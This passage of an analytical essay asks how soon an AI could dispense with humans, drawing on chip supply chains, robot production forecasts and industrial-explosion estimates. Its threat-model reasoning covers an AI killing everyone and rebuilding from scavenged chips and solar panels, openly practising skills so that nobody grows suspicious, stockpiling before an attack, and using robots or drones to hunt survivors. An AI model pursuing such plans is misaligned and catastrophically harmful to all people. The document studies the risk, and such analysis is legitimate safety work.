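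Even 6% would be a lot of computing power. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, so the equivalent of about 900,000 would still work after thirty years. The AI could make the supply last longer by running fewer chips at a time. If it ran one million and 9% failed each year, it would need 90,000 replacements a year, and 14 million spares would last about 155 years. Some spares would fail in storage before then, and fans, power supplies and network cables would fail as well. But an AI alone on Earth would probably run short of electricity or working robots long before it ran short of chips.

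Without people, the AI would need robots to replace broken parts. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) uses two and a half years of error records from Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, to project how much spare capacity larger systems would need. Even with people making repairs, operators would have to install 5–20% more capacity than they use, to cover for GPUs that are out of action. Without repairs, the share of broken GPUs would keep growing.

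### Why new chips are so hard to make

An AI would need new chips to grow or to last for centuries. Making a chip directly involves 25 countries on average, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region holds over 65% of the world market. It estimates that making every region self-sufficient would cost at least $1 trillion up front.

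Some steps in chipmaking depend on one or two companies. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports that, around 2021, two Japanese companies made 96% of the machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for advanced printing, and an Austrian company made 83% of the tools that align and bond wafers.

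If everyone were dead, trade disputes and export bans would no longer interrupt the supply. The AI could also use the thousands of machines already installed in chip factories. But it would need robots at the mines, chemical plants and ports in all these countries, and ships and lorries to carry materials between them.

The chip supply chain is less fragile than it looks when people are there to adapt to shortages. On 28 February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit a gas complex in Qatar and cut off roughly 30% of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool equipment and find leaks. The factories have no good substitute and can store only about six weeks' supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global helium shortage is a direct threat to the chipmaking supply chain*. Yet TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* found little effect on chipmakers ten weeks later. TSMC, the Taiwanese company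 that makes most advanced chips, had several suppliers and large stocks, and it recycled 80–90% of the helium it used. An AI on its own would have to find similar ways around every shortage, in every industry at once.

AI Impacts argues that a superhuman AI might work out how to do the human experts' work itself, but couldn't be sure without trying. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Practising beforehand would be conspicuous, because people would notice an AI running its own chip factory more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. To persuade or force the experts to help, it would have to control a great many people in many countries.

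I find most of this convincing for an AI that attacks soon after it arrives.

The point about practice is weaker, because practice looks suspicious only if nobody asked for it. Chipmakers want AI to take over more of the work in their factories, so an AI could develop and test its skills there openly, with funding from its owners.

A commenter on the essay agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but complained that AI Impacts had listed the AI's problems without trying to solve them as the AI would, and had missed obvious partial solutions.

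### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed such a solution in online discussions. He imagines that everyone suddenly dies, leaving one AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip. A solar panel powers the chip, and the AI controls two robots remotely. The robots search nearby houses for graphics chips and solar panels, and each new pair runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another.

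Byrnes argues that an AI could keep running for years on existing chips and solar panels after everyone was dead. Solar panels last about thirty years, and chips can last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. Its robots could be crude at first. Students have built remotely operated robots for about $20,000 that can cook and vacuum. Byrnes accepts that the AI would take a long time to make new chips, but argues that it would have no need to hurry with no people left.

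The power supply is realistic. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 and its supporting equipment need about 700 watts, which nine ordinary rooftop panels could provide on average, with batteries for the night. Byrnes put the number of chips in large data centres in the hundreds of millions. The true figure is probably much lower, but 15 million H100-equivalents would be more than enough if each AI needed only one.

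Byrnes also thinks that an AI could make chips more simply than people do, by drawing the patterns with electron beams. The machines for this are much easier to build than ASML's. Lin notes that they are too slow for mass production. Byrnes acknowledges this but says an AI could fill enormous warehouses with them, which no company could afford to do. That would get around ASML's monopoly, but the AI would still need pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps and the many other machines in a chip factory.

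One critic replied that robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without spare parts, trade and transport, and guessed that AIs would then need at least 300 years, and perhaps 3,000, to restart robot production. The critic was assuming an AI that relied on the grid. When Byrnes pointed out that the AI in his scenario had its own solar panels, the critic conceded that it could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

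Other critics doubt that the robots could copy themselves well enough. A robot made from car parts would be clumsier than the one that built it, and its own copies would be clumsier still, while the original wore out. Whether scavenging works therefore depends on how many working robots each robot can build before it breaks for good. If the average is 1.1, a thousand robots become about 2,600 after ten generations. If it is 0.9, only about 350 are left, and the number keeps falling. Nobody has measured this average for any robot. Starting with thousands of factory-made robots would give the AI more time to raise the average, but the robots would still eventually run out if it stayed below one.

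How much computing power each AI needs matters almost as much. Byrnes assumes that a mind that matches a person's and keeps learning would need roughly one chip. On that assumption, the chips Epoch AI counted could run about 15 million such minds. At 100 chips each, they could run 150,000, and at 10,000 chips each, 1,500, which is very few to rebuild an industrial economy.

The thought experiment also assumes that no one survives. A few robots scavenging in an empty city would face no danger except accidents. If 800,000 people were still alive and knew what had happened, some of them could smash the panels. The AI would then need many sites, preferably hidden or defended, and extra robots to hunt people.

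If Byrnes is right, an AI could attack much sooner, before robots ran every mine and chip factory. It could stockpile chips, panels and robots, kill everyone, and then rebuild the rest over decades. One participant in these discussions suggested a safer minimum of a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots with human-level skills. A patient AI would probably still wait for more than that, to lower the risk of failing to rebuild.

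### Ten years or fifty

The economist Noah Smith sets a higher requirement in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, writing that an AI could safely dispense with people once it controlled the whole chain of mining, chipmaking, data centres and robot manufacturing. He expects AI to need humans to act for it in the physical world "for years to come", but doesn't say how many years.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) explains how self-sufficient AI could keep multiplying without people. At first it might multiply by making its software more efficient. Later it would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, and build new buildings and power plants. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

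Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI requires AI to be doing the work already, or to be able to take it over quickly enough. An AI that could run a power station would not be self-sufficient if people still did the repairs and it had no robots to replace them. But she thinks AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own production, and that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay them by no more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough.

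Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks ten years is much too soon to expect self-sufficient AI. Cotra and Lee compared their forecasts in 2026 in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee's median forecast was fifty years, with less than a 10% chance that self-sufficient AI arrives within twenty years and a 10–20% chance that it never does.

Lee's caution comes largely from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but that hasn't happened. Lee suspects that the robots needed too many repairs and too much human help for a business with thin profits. He doesn't think they needed a technical breakthrough. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from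 a first humanoid prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots, and he doesn't think that prototype is close.

Lunch delivery is a weak guide to what companies will do when far more money is at stake, and Cotra points out that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. But Lee's other example, self-driving cars, had plenty of money behind it. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

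### Hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is that their software is not capable enough. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours, especially their hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up a fragile object is difficult because it requires exactly the right force. Human hands have many touch sensors to help with this. Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors even to record what human fingers feel, so there is no good data to train them on. Others answer that robots could use different sensors, much as self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lasers.

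Cotra considers software the more important problem, and a superhuman AI would presumably solve it. Robots already in warehouses and factories could then become much more capable after an update. Lee also accepts that robots may not need good hands, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs if reliable robots were cheap and plentiful.

However intelligent an AI was, the motors in its robots' joints would still wear out. Lee worries about robots that cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery, and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Suppose each robot broke down after a week and another robot needed a full day to repair it. One robot in seven would then spend all its time on repairs. If a repair took more than a week of work, the robots could never keep up, however many there were. A clever AI could shorten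 the repairs and design better motors, but it would still have to manufacture those motors and test how long they lasted.

Lee also expects that companies will usually prefer specialised machines. A robot arm bolted to the floor can do most of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it the parts. Such automation can raise output enormously and still leave 1–5% of the work to people. An AI that killed those people could not run the factories.

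### What chip workers know

AI Impacts argues that much of what chip engineers know is tacit knowledge, passed on through apprenticeship. Lee makes the same point by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a given machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

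Cotra suggests two ways AI systems could learn to do this work without people. Companies would profit from training AI on it, so AI systems might already have the knowledge by the time people disappeared. They might also become much better at learning, so that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Training beforehand seems safer for an AI, because trial and error is slow on a production line. A chip can spend months in the factory, and a mistake in an early step may not show up until the end.

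Chipmakers have started working toward factories that need fewer people. The Korea Times (2026) reports that SK hynix, a Korean memory-chip company, plans to have an autonomous factory by 2030 because it cannot expand fast enough to meet demand from AI. Samsung has announced a similar plan in which humanoid robots would inspect equipment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026). GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, will begin testing Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026).

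GlobalFoundries already uses Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입* that two of them have patrolled the equipment rooms beneath its Singapore factory since April, making over 90,000 inspections and completing 99% of their missions. But reading gauges and measuring temperatures is much easier than taking a machine apart, and people still deal with the faults that Spot finds.

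The repairs themselves will take longer to automate. In a 2025 survey of 79 representatives of chip companies, including Intel and Samsung, respondents expected robots to take over preventive maintenance in 8.23 years on average, and about half said ten. The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* attributes the delay to a lack of standards, because each type of machine is laid out differently. That average implies late 2033, which fits Cotra's forecast better than Lee's. But preventive maintenance is one job in one industry, and self-sufficiency requires AI to do thousands of jobs that have attracted much less investment. On the other hand, the survey was about ordinary progress in robotics, and a superhuman AI might cope with the different layouts as human technicians do, without standardisation.

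### How many people AI depends on

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Neither she nor Lee has a detailed count, and it is hard to decide whom to include. Energy industries alone employ over 60 million people worldwide, but AI uses only a small part of the energy they supply. Chip factories also need cleaners, who in turn need food, housing and doctors.

Cotra asked Lee about an intermediate stage, in which millions of robots did most of the work and a few thousand unskilled people handled the rest, with cameras on their heads and an AI giving instructions through earpieces. Lee thought an AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots replaced everyone, if the people went along with it. But he thought it would need far more than a few thousand people, probably tens of millions, because the difficult 1% of each job is spread all over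 the world. A person doing one task at a mine in Chile can't also climb telephone poles in Ohio.

This is a good argument about the present economy, which makes millions of products for people. An AI that no longer had to supply anyone with cars, clothes or medicine could shut down most of that production and concentrate the rest in a few regions. That might considerably reduce the number of people it needed, though it would still have to get some ores from elsewhere, such as Chile.

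The number of people an AI still needs affects how soon it could attack. Cotra notes that once an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group that it had coerced or recruited could keep it running. An AI that needed tens of millions would have to control something like a medium-sized country.

### What would change their minds

Cotra wants someone to map everything that goes into producing AI, including how many people, machines and power plants it takes to keep millions of AI systems running, and how many of those people could die without affecting the systems. If she is right about the next ten years, the number of people needed should fall steadily as machines, whether or not they look human, take over more tasks. She would also track the quality of robot hands and find out whether $100 million could buy a really good one. If it could, the obstacle would be cost, which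 usually falls with mass production. If general-purpose robots made no progress over the next couple of years, she would push back her forecast for when robots could replace people. She would still allow some chance that a superintelligence would develop self-replicating nanotechnology first.

Lee would pay most attention to humanoid robots, especially their cost and how easily people can repair them. Rapid progress in specialised machines would not impress him much, because he expects them to keep needing people beside them. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong and that self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon.

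## How many robots could be built by 2030

Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots for signs that he was wrong. That number is rising rapidly, but from almost nothing, and even with perfect software, an AI would need millions of these robots to replace human workers.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study Epoch AI published in April, estimates how many robots a year the world could make three years after robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. Nearly every business would then want them, and money would no longer limit production. The estimate assumes that people still run the factories.

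### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

The world makes about 50 million robots a year, but nearly all of them are drones or wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. These robots could not keep a power station running.

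If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so their purchases are weak evidence of how many robots companies would buy to do real work. Denain and Rivière consider the ten-month doubling time for quadrupeds more reliable, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

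Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to the market research firm Counterpoint (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) expects over 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 figure. That growth rate implies a doubling time of a little over seven months.

Other counts differ a lot. For the first half of 2026 alone, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (TechNode, 2026) gives about 19,100, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites nearly 25,000. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). The counts may differ partly because sources disagree on whether a robot with arms and wheels is a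 humanoid.

Most of these robots still don't do factory work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, so the objection to the six-month trend still applies.

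### What the robots can do

Two months before the production study, the same researchers reviewed how well robots performed 14 tasks without human control. Their review, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found that robots did best where people could design the surroundings to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks thousands of kinds of items in warehouses at close to human speed. Roboticists told the researchers that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. A robot from the company DYNA folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60% of human speed.

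Assembly was much harder. No robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer. In the best attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, a robot at Berkeley held the planks in place while a person screwed them together. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence could unlock a door with a key, but it took about five times as long as a person, and there was no evidence that it could open a different door. The company's robots succeeded only about half the time across the set of difficult tasks that included the key.

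Rivière and Denain consider this last problem, which they call transfer, the main obstacle. A robot that has practised on one lock or one kind of plank often fails on another. Part of the reason is a shortage of training data. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) used to train one language model with the million recorded attempts at tasks in a large robotics collection. A superhuman AI might learn from far fewer examples, or practise in simulation, so this shortage may not last long after such an AI arrives.

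Robots typically work at a third to a tenth of human speed, though they can work longer. A robot that worked 20 hours a day at a third of human speed would do about 83% as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift. At a tenth of human speed, it would do 25% as much as the person.

Current humanoids can't work 20 hours without frequent charging. *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026) puts their running time at two to four hours and reports that their hands still regularly fail when adjusting to unfamiliar objects. The batteries are the easier problem, because a factory can buy spares and at least one Chinese humanoid can change its own. Hands are improving. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026) describes robots in Chinese garment factories that handle soft fabric, which stretches if gripped too hard and slips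 away if gripped too lightly.

By August 2026 humanoids were working in BMW, Hyundai and Tesla plants, but *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that several economists and roboticists doubted they made the plants more efficient. Videos don't settle the question, because a demonstration might show the one success in a hundred attempts, as *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) warns.

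Robot joints also wear out. The company Reflex Robotics is trying to make joints that last 20 million bends, according to Life.ru's summary of an Economist article. A joint that bent every three seconds for 20 hours a day would reach that limit in about two years and three months. This is a target, so joints made in 2026 presumably fail sooner. Somebody then has to replace them, and none of the 14 tasks that Rivière and Denain examined involved repairing a machine. The most similar tasks, which involved computer cables and furniture, were among those robots did worst.

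The surge in the production study therefore assumes robots far better than those of 2026.

### Tanks, aircraft and drones

The study's first method was to look at how much production sped up in past emergencies. The first two columns of figures below show how many times larger output became each year, before and after demand jumped. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
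|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the highest and lowest cases. Synthetic rubber production grew fast because the industry had barely existed, and building it still took four years. Drones have a low figure in the table, but their production began in small workshops and climbed to more than two million a year, which shows that some machines don't need big factories.

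To apply these figures to humanoids, the study assumes that demand begins to surge at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened to nine months. That output still looks reasonable, since companies shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 64,000 a year. If the rate doubled every nine months, it would reach about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

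A nine-month doubling time means output grows about 2.5-fold each year. A speed-up of 1.4 raises this to 3.5-fold, and one of 2.2 raises it to 5.5-fold. After three years, production would rise from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 9 and 34 million a year, which the study rounds to 10–30 million.

It's hard to say whether the wartime comparison is too optimistic. Governments at war could order car companies to make tanks, and robot companies have no such power. But a machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would have a much stronger reason to solve any problems that came up. The comparison also doesn't show which supplies would run out first.

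### Factories

The second method was to work out what robot makers would need, starting with buildings. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production of cars eight months after breaking ground. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with an unlimited budget, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. The estimate for China matters more now, because Chinese companies shipped over 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026.

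The study bases its estimate of floor space mainly on Agility Robotics' factory in Oregon, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume that such a factory would reach 60% of its target. At that rate, ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The workforce would be small for such an important project, with about 40,000 people to build the plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

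The estimate's weak point is that the Oregon factory was making only 150–500 robots a year at the time of the study. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) reports that Agility has contracts for 1,000 of its newest model, so it has had no reason to run the factory at full capacity. As a rough check, *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) describes a factory of about 14,000 square metres that the Chinese company UBTECH opened in September 2026, where it aims to make over 10,000 robots a year. At that density, making ten million robots a year would take about 150 million square feet, a third more than the study's estimate. The difference hardly changes the conclusion, but UBTECH's output figure is also a target.

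### Gears

Most parts would not limit production. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of that supply. Batteries, bearings and wiring are similarly plentiful. But torque sensors, which measure twisting force, would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the special screws that drive some joints would run short at about 1.5 million.

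Precision gears would run short first. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so each main joint in a robot needs a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for force. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as those in the thighs, and four of another type common in elbows. Factories make about three million planetary reducers a year and two million of the other type, so the supply of either would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year.

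Even that limit assumes that the makers of robotic arms and other machines give up all their reducers. Better hands could lower the limit further. Each hand of Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints. Denain and Rivière think that if other companies copied this, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Warehouse robots can do without such hands, but an AI might need them on robots that repair chipmaking machines.

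Shipments in 2026 are about a tenth of the limit, so reducers are not yet slowing production. They are also much easier to make than chips, since they don't require clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres. According to the study, reducer output should at least quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, and could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged, which would be enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

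### Output at the end of 2030

If the surge began at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and have only about two years of fast growth. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

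These estimates are lower than the 10–30 million from the wartime comparison, but far above ordinary forecasts. IDC (2026), another market research firm, expects companies to ship about 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Its forecast is lower because it doesn't assume the surge.

The figures are also annual production rates, and fewer robots would exist than the highest rates suggest. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 to 10 million a year, companies would make about 7.5 million humanoids over the three years, and fewer if much of 2028 went to construction. Working 20 hours a day, 7.5 million robots could replace about 19 million people on eight-hour shifts if they worked at human speed, or about 6 million at a third of that speed. Ajeya Cotra guessed that AI depends on tens of millions of people, so even the plausible case would probably leave an AI short of workers at the end of 2030. The robots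 would also belong to thousands of companies that had bought them for other purposes, and some would have worn out.

Drone production could grow sooner. By the study's estimate, 100–200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030, and 300–500 million is physically plausible. An AI could therefore have enough drones to attack people long before it had enough robots to do their work.

### Superhuman managers

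Denain and Rivière deliberately assume that ordinary engineers and managers direct the expansion, and mostly set aside robots building more robots. Changing either of these assumptions could make production much faster.

A superhuman AI might design a humanoid that needs fewer precision gears, find idle machine tools that could cut them, and plan every factory at once. Part of the time it takes people to build a factory is spent waiting for decisions, permits and late deliveries. Better management could shorten those waits, but it could do less to shorten the time needed to install heavy machines and check that they work. When Tesla built its Shanghai factory in eight months, the company was already hurrying and had a cooperative government.

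In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd gives a more optimistic estimate. He argues that converting factories that now make cars and other goods could raise world production to about a billion robots a year, possibly within five years. He assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 20%. Ten doublings would then bring a $100,000 robot down to about $11,000, cheap enough to attract enormous demand.

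The car industry already uses enough material to build a billion humanoid robots a year. It makes roughly 90 million vehicles annually, and at 1.5 tonnes each they weigh as much as nearly two billion 70-kilogram robots. A car plant could also provide the building and the workers, but production would be delayed by a shortage of gears. Each humanoid needs 20 or more precision reducers, which cars don't contain, and a billion humanoids a year would need about 2,000 times as many as today's factories could supply.

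Robots could help make those gears and build the factories. Denain and Rivière expect this to shorten their timelines once companies have deployed the first few waves of capable robots.

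## How quickly robot-run factories could multiply

If robots could build more robots, and the factories that make them, their numbers could grow much faster than human engineers could manage. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, call this accelerating growth an industrial explosion. They expect it to happen in three stages, with AI first directing human workers, then robots replacing those workers, and eventually nanotechnology that can build almost anything. They call the paper a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods.

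They expect the industrial explosion to begin after AI has started rapidly improving itself, and to move more slowly at first. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company that designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them. AI algorithms also double in efficiency in a year or less, while robots take perhaps one to four years. A superhuman AI could therefore exist for some time before robots began to multiply quickly.

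### Getting more from human workers

In the first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that workers become twice as productive, that better management makes firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs. Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round to ten. An online summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen within a few years.

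The figure for individual workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs. In one study, a worker three standard deviations above average was about 1.6 times as productive as the average worker, and in another, 1.9 times. David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, objected that this assumes a normal distribution, in which nobody is very far above average. If productivity instead has a "fat tail", the best workers could be many times better than the rest, and the possible gain would be larger. Benjamin Todd replied that studies usually find a normal distribution, except in elite knowledge work. Manheim pointed out that most of these studies measure work in which nobody could be extremely productive anyway.

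Manheim's objection would make the first stage faster, but there are stronger reasons to think that tenfold is too high. An AI's instructions can't give a welder steadier hands. Manual workers also far outnumber office workers worldwide, so even if every office worker switched to manual work, the manual workforce would not double. With a 1.6-fold gain from workers, a 1.7-fold gain from firms (the low end of the evidence) and no extra people, output would rise 2.7-fold. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so further growth requires robots.

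### The first doubling

In the second stage, robots can do every physical job, including making more robots. Different machines make gears, motors and factory buildings, and together they reproduce the whole system, so no single robot has to copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling would take about a year or less, based on how much factories produce relative to the value of their capital. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. They could have doubled that stock in about two years if they had made only more buildings and equipment. Superhuman management might make this two to four times faster.

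They also calculate how long a humanoid would have to work to pay for its own construction. The simplest calculation gives five months. Including complications, such as the factories the robots would need, raises this to one or two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about a year. They trust this method less. They put the first doubling at about one year in the main text but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix, a difference that greatly affects the total time.

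*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, tests the one-year figure with much more detailed data. Binder starts with US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and adds data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. He then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything.

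With robots that cost $30,000 and today's factory hours, the economy doubles in 1.2 years. If robots and computing power cost ten times as much, doubling takes just over two years. Running factories around the clock would speed growth up, while costlier mining, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays would slow it down. With all of these effects included, doubling still takes about 1.2 years. This supports Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, but the two estimates are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method.

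Before the economy could grow at that rate, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of American output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year "within a few years". This build-up would come before the annual doublings, and would begin only when AI can do the physical work.

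### From one million robots to one billion

Going from one million robots to one billion takes ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, or ten years at one doubling a year. Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster, because industries learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Costs halve after about three doublings of production across the whole economy, one to 2.5 in hardware industries, and two to ten in energy.

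They assume that if robots become twice as easy to make, they can multiply twice as fast. If this happens with every three doublings in the number of robots, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last. The first would take a year, the second about ten months and the third under eight, so all ten would take about four and a half years. The table shows how much the total depends on these assumptions.

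| Time each doubling takes | Total if the first takes one year | Total if the first takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 10 years | 30 years |
| 13% less than the last | 5.8 years | 17.3 years |
| A fifth less than the last | 4.5 years | 13.4 years |
| Half as long as the last | 2 years | 6 years |

If every doubling took a fifth less time than the one before, the number of robots would become infinite after five years. The pattern must therefore end at some point, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

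A more basic problem is that the learning curves measure cost in money. Companies have often cut costs by replacing workers with machinery, so each tonne of steel now requires more equipment. This saves money when workers are expensive, but it slows down how quickly industry can copy itself. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies his method to American records going back to 1947 and finds that the maximum growth rate of an automated industry has more than halved since then, even though goods became cheaper.

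An AI could reverse some of this. If robot labour were cheap, it could return to older methods that used less machinery and leave out offices, driver's cabs and everything else that exists for people. It could also build cheaper equipment that wore out sooner. Binder estimates that these changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new technology. He is most confident about removing what only people need. Some of his other figures, for how much lighter or less durable equipment could be, are rough guesses generated by the AI model Claude.

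### Fruit flies and sunlight

Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of an eventual doubling time of days or weeks mainly on how fast living things multiply. Fruit flies can double in number within days in ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Some bacteria take only hours, but they may be too simple to rebuild a modern economy.

The comparison with fruit flies leaves out much of the work robots would have to do, because a fruit fly makes its offspring from sugar and protein that other organisms have already produced, while robots would have to start with ore, sand and air. Plants are a better comparison in that respect because they also grow from simple raw materials, but robots would have to make computer chips as well, which plants don't.

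The paper also considers whether robots would run out of energy before reaching this speed. If each robot used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion of them. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids had been built by 2025, which leaves room for a billionfold increase. Extending the learning curves that far cuts the doubling time to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones, and less than a second on aggressive ones. The last figure is absurd, which shows that such a long extrapolation is weak evidence. The calculation also leaves out factories and power lines, as the paper acknowledges.

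Their third stage relies on small things usually being quicker to build than large ones. If the nanotechnology they have in mind is possible, it could make growth faster than ordinary factories allow. An engineer who commented on Binder's series suggested a less exotic version. Many industrial processes, though not ovens or electric motors, run five times as fast at a fifth of the size, so a miniature machine shop might copy itself in about five weeks and then start making full-sized machines.

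Davidson still takes very fast growth seriously. In January 2026, he and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doubling times and how natural resources might limit growth in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

### Electricity

Binder assumes that a robot uses about one kilowatt. A billion robots working around the clock would then need almost 8,800 terawatt-hours a year, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. This excludes the electricity used by the chips that control them.

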